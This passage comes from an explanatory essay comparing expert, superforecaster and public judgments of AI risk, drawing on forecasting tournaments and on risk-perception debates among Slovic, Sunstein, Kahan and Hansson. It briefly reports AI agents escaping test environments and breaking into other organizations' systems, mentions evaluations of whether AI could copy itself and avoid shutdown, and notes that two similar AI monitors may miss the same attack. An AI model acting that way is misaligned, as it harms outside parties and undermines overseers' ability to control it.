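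The format may have made persuasion harder. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, former participants complain of hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and teams made up mostly of anonymous usernames. One commenter says that 51 percent of the experts and 19 percent of the superforecasters dropped out.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how it brought together 11 experts who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

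Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. Yet the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell only from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of the six cited the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release, rather than an argument from the skeptics.

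Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform human thinking in almost all economically relevant areas by 2100, so they disagreed mainly about other things. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps, whereas the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior demonstrated.

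These starting points led to very different timetables. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. But the two groups gave fairly similar chances, 40 and 30 percent respectively, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute about this century is therefore about timing, and no one has a track record of predicting events centuries ahead.

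### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions with earlier deadlines. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scores the first 38 of 172. Four concerned AI progress: three standard tests of language models, and the date AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

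| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across all the scored questions, though, experts answering in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. On climate technology, the experts made the larger errors. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, so they may have been partly lucky that AI was the technology that sped up.

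Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical accuracy would have put them at about the third percentile of tournament participants. Practice at forecasting and months of work on the questions seem the most likely reasons. Specialist knowledge can't be the main reason, because the superforecasters did as well as the specialists. However, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

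The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so these results don't settle who is right about extinction.

Forecasters can learn fairly well from their predictions about AI progress, because results arrive within months. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster describes realizing by early March that a mid-January prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete was too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecasts were close on most of the five technical tests but less accurate on AI's effects outside the laboratory. The forecasters expected three leading AI companies to have annualized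 revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### The expert panel and the public

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, allows similar checks with more people. The institute says the panel's members include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. In the first three rounds, in 2025, the public predicted less AI progress than the experts in 71 percent of comparisons between the groups' median forecasts, and more in 21 percent.

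One event in the panel's long-range forecasts has already happened. The institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance of this happening by 2040, while the most skeptical quarter gave 30 percent or less. *Wave 2* (2025) dates the survey to August and September 2025. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced on November 20, 2026, that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. One success can't show that 60 percent was too low, because events with a 60 percent chance usually happen. Still, the proof came only 14 months after the survey, which fits the earlier pattern of experts underestimating AI.

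The institute repeated a question about AI's importance after nine months, using a scale whose maximum, 10, means a change as large as the rise of humans. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, experts raised their expectations for 2040 by an average of 0.20 points, superforecasters by 0.39 and the public by 0.07. The superforecasters had underestimated AI most in the earlier tournament and revised their expectations most here, as we would expect of people who learn from feedback.

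In spring 2026 the institute also asked about AI's harms and benefits. The first row of the table gives median probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The other rows give the share of people who agreed.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
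| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The experts were more hopeful about AI than the public, but they also thought a deadly or very costly accident or attack was much more likely. Both views make sense if the experts expect AI to become more powerful. The public's gloomier view of AI doesn't seem to come from expecting more disasters of this size, at least among the people the institute surveyed.

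### Stakes, self-selection and narrow knowledge

Experts may also make errors that lay people would not. One possible cause is a stake in the field, which might explain why Sjöberg's nuclear specialists and the toxicologists in industry saw so little risk in their own work. There is little evidence of this among AI researchers. The institute compared LEAP's four kinds of experts on questions about AI progress, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. But the comparisons could have missed such a bias, because only 20 of the industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, and someone can forecast progress impartially while playing down its dangers.

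The heads of AI companies have the largest stakes, and they expected much faster progress than the panel did. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and said that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. Such forecasts may attract investors, but they may also attract regulators, so it is hard to say whether a stake should lead someone to forecast faster or slower progress. Having a stake also doesn't make a forecast wrong, and in mathematics, at least, progress has been closer to Amodei's expectations than to the median panelist's.

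The evidence for self-selection is better. According to a comment on the tournament's announcement, which quotes the tournament's report, about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement regard AI as a threat to humanity's survival. For the 2023 follow-up, the institute found its concerned participants through the same movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because the study chose these participants for their concern, their 25 percent figure can't represent what AI experts in general believe.

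People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so a generally pessimistic outlook probably accounts for part of their worry. The same comment gives the experts' median for extinction from nuclear war as 0.55 percent, about seven times the superforecasters' figure, which is nearly the same ratio as for AI. Specialists may give higher estimates because they know something that generalists don't, or because people who fear a particular disaster have a good reason to make a career of preventing it.

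Belief in a technology can have a similar effect. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an older survey, people from conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median 90 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of matching them in most professions. Among 100 leading AI researchers, the median was 50 percent.

But self-selection can't explain all the concern. The invitation to Grace and colleagues' survey didn't mention danger, and the median estimates of the chance of extinction or something as bad were still 5 percent or more.

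The third possible bias is that experts know their own specialty but not the arguments about other dangers. Field found only a weak link between unfamiliarity with safety research and skepticism about catastrophe, and the 2023 skeptics stayed skeptical after learning the opposing arguments. LEAP's economists and computer scientists also made similar forecasts. But Epoch AI's forecasters, most of whom had some experience in AI, expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 percent did. Epoch AI also mentions a study in which biology experts greatly underestimated how much AI could help people with biological tasks. Experts can evidently misjudge questions that combine their own subject with another, as most questions about displacement and misuse do.

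### The record to December 2026

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, but they named AI only as a possible cause. LEAP's median expert had forecast that such jobs would grow 2 percent by 2030, compared with 6.8 percent if the trend continued. Higher interest rates or companies correcting for overhiring during the pandemic could also produce a shortfall. Economists can use each month's new data to test these explanations by comparing occupations that AI can largely take over with similar ones that it can't.

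Crime records show total losses more clearly than AI's part in them. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022, but that total includes crimes committed without AI. LEAP's median expert expects the total to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, so the forecast can be compared with the result within a few years. Meanwhile, the losses give some support to experts and the public, who both rank misuse high among AI's dangers.

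AI agents have also left their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems, as in the Hugging Face incident. Such cases don't show how often a more capable system would do this, or whether people could still stop it.

### Catastrophes without a record

A few quiet years can hardly distinguish a small risk of catastrophe from a tiny one. For 2030, the tournament's AI experts gave a 0.35 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters gave 0.01 percent. Suppose someone thinks each group equally likely to be right, and 2030 passes without a catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of the experts then change by a factor of

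$$\frac{1 - 0.0035}{1 - 0.0001} \approx 0.997$$

The probability that the experts were right falls from 50 percent to 49.9 percent. The mathematics gold medal was far more informative. The AI experts had given it a 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent, so the same calculation raises the probability that the experts were right from 50 percent to about 79 percent. This applies only to their forecasts of that contest.

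Smaller events can still provide evidence about the steps that might lead to a catastrophe. The 2023 participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap.

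The speed of AI progress is another indirect clue. LEAP's median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress to 2030 is slow and at 10 percent if it is rapid. Someone who accepts those figures should become more worried if AI advances faster than expected. But the link between progress and catastrophe is also a judgment, and it has not yet been tested against outcomes.

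## When a different ranking is a mistake and when it is a difference in values

Outcomes can show that a forecast was wrong, but people also rank dangers by what they care about. Someone who ranks job loss above misalignment may think an AI catastrophe very unlikely, or may object more strongly to harm that makes other people rich. Psychologists, lawyers and philosophers have long argued over how much of the gap between experts and the public comes from errors and how much from values. Most of their examples are older hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides, but the arguments also apply to AI.

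### Slovic's defense of lay judgment

Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists who developed the psychometric method, thinks experts and the public each notice things the other misses. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), a critical review of Slovic's collected papers, quotes him as saying that the public's idea of risk is "much richer than that of experts". Slovic thinks that even when two hazards are expected to kill the same number of people, people can have good reason to find one worse, for example because its victims can't refuse or control it, because others get the benefits, or because it threatens future generations.

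He also thinks death counts miss much of the damage. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody, but it led to stricter rules, less use of reactors around the world and more opposition to nuclear power.

Slovic's ideas have had some influence on regulators. When the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the benefits of limiting arsenic, it tested the effect of valuing the risk 7 percent more highly because people could not choose or control their exposure.

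### Sunstein and probability neglect

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Slovic's research. He thinks that when experts and the public disagree, the experts usually have the facts right, and that policy should follow their estimates of costs and benefits. In the late 1980s the EPA found that the public worried most about problems such as radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites, which its experts did not consider high risks. The public worried least about indoor radon and other indoor air pollution, which the experts rated as high risks. The agency's spending seemed to follow the public's worries.

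Sunstein points out that participants in psychometric studies only rated features that researchers had supplied. Someone who wrongly believes that a hazard kills many people may call it dreadful for that reason. On one of Slovic's lists of 90 hazards, smoking ranked 9th and marijuana 85th. People choose both, so beliefs about how many people each one kills seem to explain the gap better than consent does.

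This objection is weaker for nuclear power. In 1979, the students and League members rated it riskiest, although they expected it to cause few deaths in an average year. But they also feared a disaster far deadlier than the official assessment described, and they may have been wrong about the facts.

Sunstein (2002) describes a more specific mistake called **probability neglect**, which is focusing on how bad an outcome would be and giving too little weight to how likely it is. People tend to do this when they feel strong emotions. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical participant would pay $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance of a painful electric shock and $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of the same shock. It's hard to think of values that would justify those two prices, since the shock, the victim and the degree of consent are the same in both cases.

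Sunstein concedes that when nobody can assign a probability, it may be sensible to concentrate on the worst case. Misalignment is arguably a danger of this kind. He also accepts that lay people sometimes rationally care about values that experts disregard. In his review of Slovic, he calls experts "genuinely obtuse" if they consider only the number of lives at stake.

So the two men disagree less about whether values should count than about how often values explain the public's fears. Sunstein also wants the values spelled out. Instead of asking whether a risk is voluntary, he would ask whether people know about it and how hard it is to avoid. On the second question, most people can easily avoid a chatbot's bad advice, while a clerk can hardly avoid an employer's decision to automate the office.

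Sunstein borrows another explanation from the social scientist Howard Margolis, who thinks people often see a hazard's risks without its benefits. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts thought the risk was small. They changed their minds when the work closed the schools for weeks. If Margolis is right, people who expect fewer benefits from AI than scientists do should also see more risk, but in Bao's surveys the two groups rated the risks about the same.

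### Cultural cognition

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) criticize Sunstein's later book on the same subject. They argue that people form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their view of how society should work, a tendency they call **cultural cognition**. For example, someone who admires private enterprise tends to doubt that industry is dangerous, while someone who blames private enterprise for inequality readily believes that industry is dangerous. If so, people's values affect how likely they think a harm is, as well as how much they mind it.

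Kahan and colleagues say this explains disagreements among experts better than Sunstein's account does. They also object to handing decisions to experts who use cost-benefit analysis, because that would remove the public's ideas about a good society from the law along with the public's factual errors.

Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is mostly another product of limited reasoning. Kahan's later account of the dispute, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), quotes Sunstein's view that it is "hardly undemocratic" for officials to ignore factual errors. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), Kahan and Slovic answered that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing the public's perceptions in this way.

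Part of this dispute can be tested. The Cultural Cognition Project found that the people most inclined to reason deliberately were the most divided over climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. If cultural cognition came from careless thinking, they should have been less divided than other people.

In one experiment, participants had to work out what a table of results showed. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better, whatever their politics. When the same kind of table was about gun control and crime, being good with numbers helped much more if the right answer suited the participant's politics.

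These results are good evidence against Sunstein's diagnosis, but they don't show that the beliefs deserve the respect owed to values. A participant who misread the gun control table got the answer wrong, however much thought went into it. The results also suggest that skill with numbers won't protect AI researchers from this bias if a view of AI becomes part of who they are. Such a bias could help explain why the 2023 forecasters hardly changed their minds after weeks of study, but so could honest disagreement about how fast the world changes.

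### Hansson on expected deaths

Comparisons of experts and the public often treat expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability) as the "true" risk. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson, 2005) gives two reasons why this measure is not neutral.

Ranking dangers by expected deaths treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths as equal to a 1 in 10 chance of 10 deaths. Both come to one expected death, but someone can have moral reasons to think one is worse, and advocates of precaution would put more effort into preventing the larger disaster. Expected deaths also leave out who takes the risk and who gains from it. Risking my own life to get rich is different from risking someone else's for the same purpose, even if the probability of death is the same.

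Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, also thinks that risk analysts suffer from a "tuxedo syndrome", in which they act as if they were at a roulette table, where the odds are known, when they are entering an unexplored jungle. Suppose an accident requires two safety valves to fail in the same year, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of failing that year. Multiplying gives 1 in 250,000, but that figure is correct only if the failures are independent, and bad maintenance could disable both valves. A developer that relies on two AI monitors trained on similar data has the same problem, because both may miss the same attack.

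People can't act on every danger they can imagine. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might convert all the water on Earth into itself and end life. Polywater turned out not to exist, and scientists might never have learned this if they had stopped their experiments because of the warning.

Hansson suggests taking unknown dangers more seriously when acting is clearly more uncertain than not acting, when the technology is new, when its effects have no clear limits in space or time, and when it disturbs a complex system that may not recover. A much more capable AI system that can act across the internet meets these conditions far better than a program that sorts insurance claims. The first condition is the most debatable, because a country that holds back may fear what a rival will build.

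### Taking a ranking apart

To find out why two people rank dangers differently, it helps to divide their concern about each danger into three parts:

$$\text{concern} = p \times h \times w$$

Here *p* is the probability of the harm, *h* is its size, and *w* is a weight for who bears it and whether they agreed to it. Someone who thinks neither matters sets *w* to 1 for every harm.

In an invented example, Ruth and Carl agree that there is a 60 percent chance of mass job losses, which they score at 20 points of harm, and a 1 percent chance of a misalignment catastrophe, which they score at 1,000. Ruth doubles any harm from which other people profit, so she doubles the job losses but not the catastrophe, in which the developers would suffer too. Carl triples any harm to people who can't agree to it, such as future generations. He triples the catastrophe but not the job losses, because he thinks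 workers can at least vote and bargain.

| | Probability × harm | Ruth's weight | Ruth's concern | Carl's weight | Carl's concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 12 | 2 | 24 | 1 | 12 |
| Misalignment | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 30 |

Ruth ranks displacement first and Carl ranks misalignment first, although they agree on every probability and neither has made a mistake. The weights have to be fairly large to change the ranking. An adjustment of 7 percent, like the EPA's for arsenic, would raise misalignment only from 10 to 10.7 and leave displacement first.

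Suppose Nadia and Joel set all their weights at 1 and accept the same harms and the same 60 percent probability of job losses. They differ only on the probability of misalignment, which Nadia puts at 0.38 percent and Joel at 3 percent. These were the median forecasts of superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, for human extinction from AI by 2100 in the 2022 tournament.

| | Nadia's concern | Joel's concern |
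|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 12 | 12 |
| Misalignment | 3.8 | 30 |

They also rank the two dangers in opposite orders, but at least one of them has the probability wrong. Anyone who shares their values should put misalignment first if its probability is above 1.2 percent, since 1.2 percent of 1,000 is 12. The threshold is 2.4 percent for Ruth and 0.4 percent for Carl, so even those two could agree if strong evidence showed that the probability was above 2.4 percent or below 0.4 percent.

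The formula simplifies a good deal. Some people think it is wrong to impose a deadly risk on anyone without consent, however small the probability, and no multiplier can represent that view. The size of the harm also depends on both facts and values. Comparing job losses with deaths, for example, requires a factual estimate of how many people would lose their jobs and a value judgment about how many lost careers are as bad as one death.

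The example also shows why probability neglect is hard to spot in a ranking. Someone who cares about all the people who might ever live could put the harm of extinction at 1,000,000 points instead of 1,000. That person would rank misalignment first whether its probability were 0.38 percent or 3 percent, which looks as if they were ignoring probability. A better test is whether their concern, or what they would give up to prevent the danger, grows as the probability rises.

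### The clerk and the researcher

Suppose AI saves an insurance industry's customers and owners $1 billion a year, while 10,000 clerks each lose $60,000 a year in pay, or $600 million in total. A clerk and an AI researcher both accept these figures. The researcher sees a net gain of $400 million and calls the change good. The clerk objects that the savings go to other people, and that nobody has offered to share them with the clerks.

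Both are reasoning soundly. Cost-benefit analysis shows that the winners could compensate the clerks and still be better off, but not that they will compensate them. If the winners did pay the $600 million, the clerk might worry much less about displacement while believing the same things about what AI can do. The payment might not make up for the whole loss, because the clerk would still have lost a profession.

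Whether self-interest is a bias depends on the question. If a pollster asks how worried they are, a clerk whose job is threatened by AI should say "very", and a researcher whose career is helped by it can honestly say "not at all". If the pollster asks how many jobs the country will lose, their own prospects shouldn't affect the answer. Pew's experts were much more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit them personally, and less likely to expect it to reduce the number of jobs overall. Expecting to benefit personally is not a mistake, but it would be a bias if it made the experts less likely to predict job losses.

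### What evidence could correct

| Part of a ranking | Example | What evidence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Will AI replace most claims clerks? | Settle it within years for job loss, but mostly give indirect clues for misalignment |
| Amount of harm | How long do laid-off clerks stay out of work? | Measure it for job loss and common crimes, but not for an unprecedented catastrophe |
| Comparison of harms | How many lost careers are as bad as one death? | Very little |
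| Weight for fairness and consent | Should it matter that the clerks had no say? | Show who loses, who gains and who knew, but not how much this should count |

People can still argue about the last two rows. Someone who demands consent from workers but not from future generations should explain why, and may change one of those views after trying. Sunstein wants policy to include the public's values only if people still hold them after this kind of reflection. The same condition should apply to experts' values, including the common assumption that a dollar lost by a clerk matters no more than a dollar gained by a shareholder.

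### Whether public dread of AI is irrational

The public's dread of AI doesn't seem merely irrational, because people don't appear to exaggerate the chance of disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public thought a deadly or very costly AI event much less likely than the experts did. The German public and experts agreed that criminal misuse was the riskiest scenario. The public's sense of unfairness also has a basis, since Saeri and colleagues' panel thought that the people most vulnerable to AI's harms were mostly not those responsible for preventing them.

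Some of the dread may still be a mistake. When the German public and experts disagreed about whether humans would soon lose control of AI, they disagreed about a fact, so they can't both be right, whatever their views about consent or fairness. People who rely on the affect heuristic are also mistaken when they treat news about AI's usefulness as evidence of its safety. Some of the public may instead be too calm about misalignment, since McMillan and colleagues report that people often either overestimate rare disasters or dismiss them entirely.

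Lay judgment can also be unwise. College graduates' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe depended so heavily on how researchers asked that at least one set of answers can't have come from a richer understanding of risk. AI researchers' forecasts also changed with the wording, so experts can't claim that all their answers are carefully considered either.

Sjöberg (2006), in *Rational Risk Perception*, doubts that a society should want everyone to agree about risks. If everyone saw high risks, the cost would be enormous, and if everyone saw low ones, some hazards would be neglected, as pollution was in the Soviet Union, which had no free press. This is a good argument for keeping both worried and unworried people in the debate about misalignment, where nobody knows the probability, but it gives little reason to keep disagreeing about something that can be counted, such as how many clerks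 lost their jobs last year.
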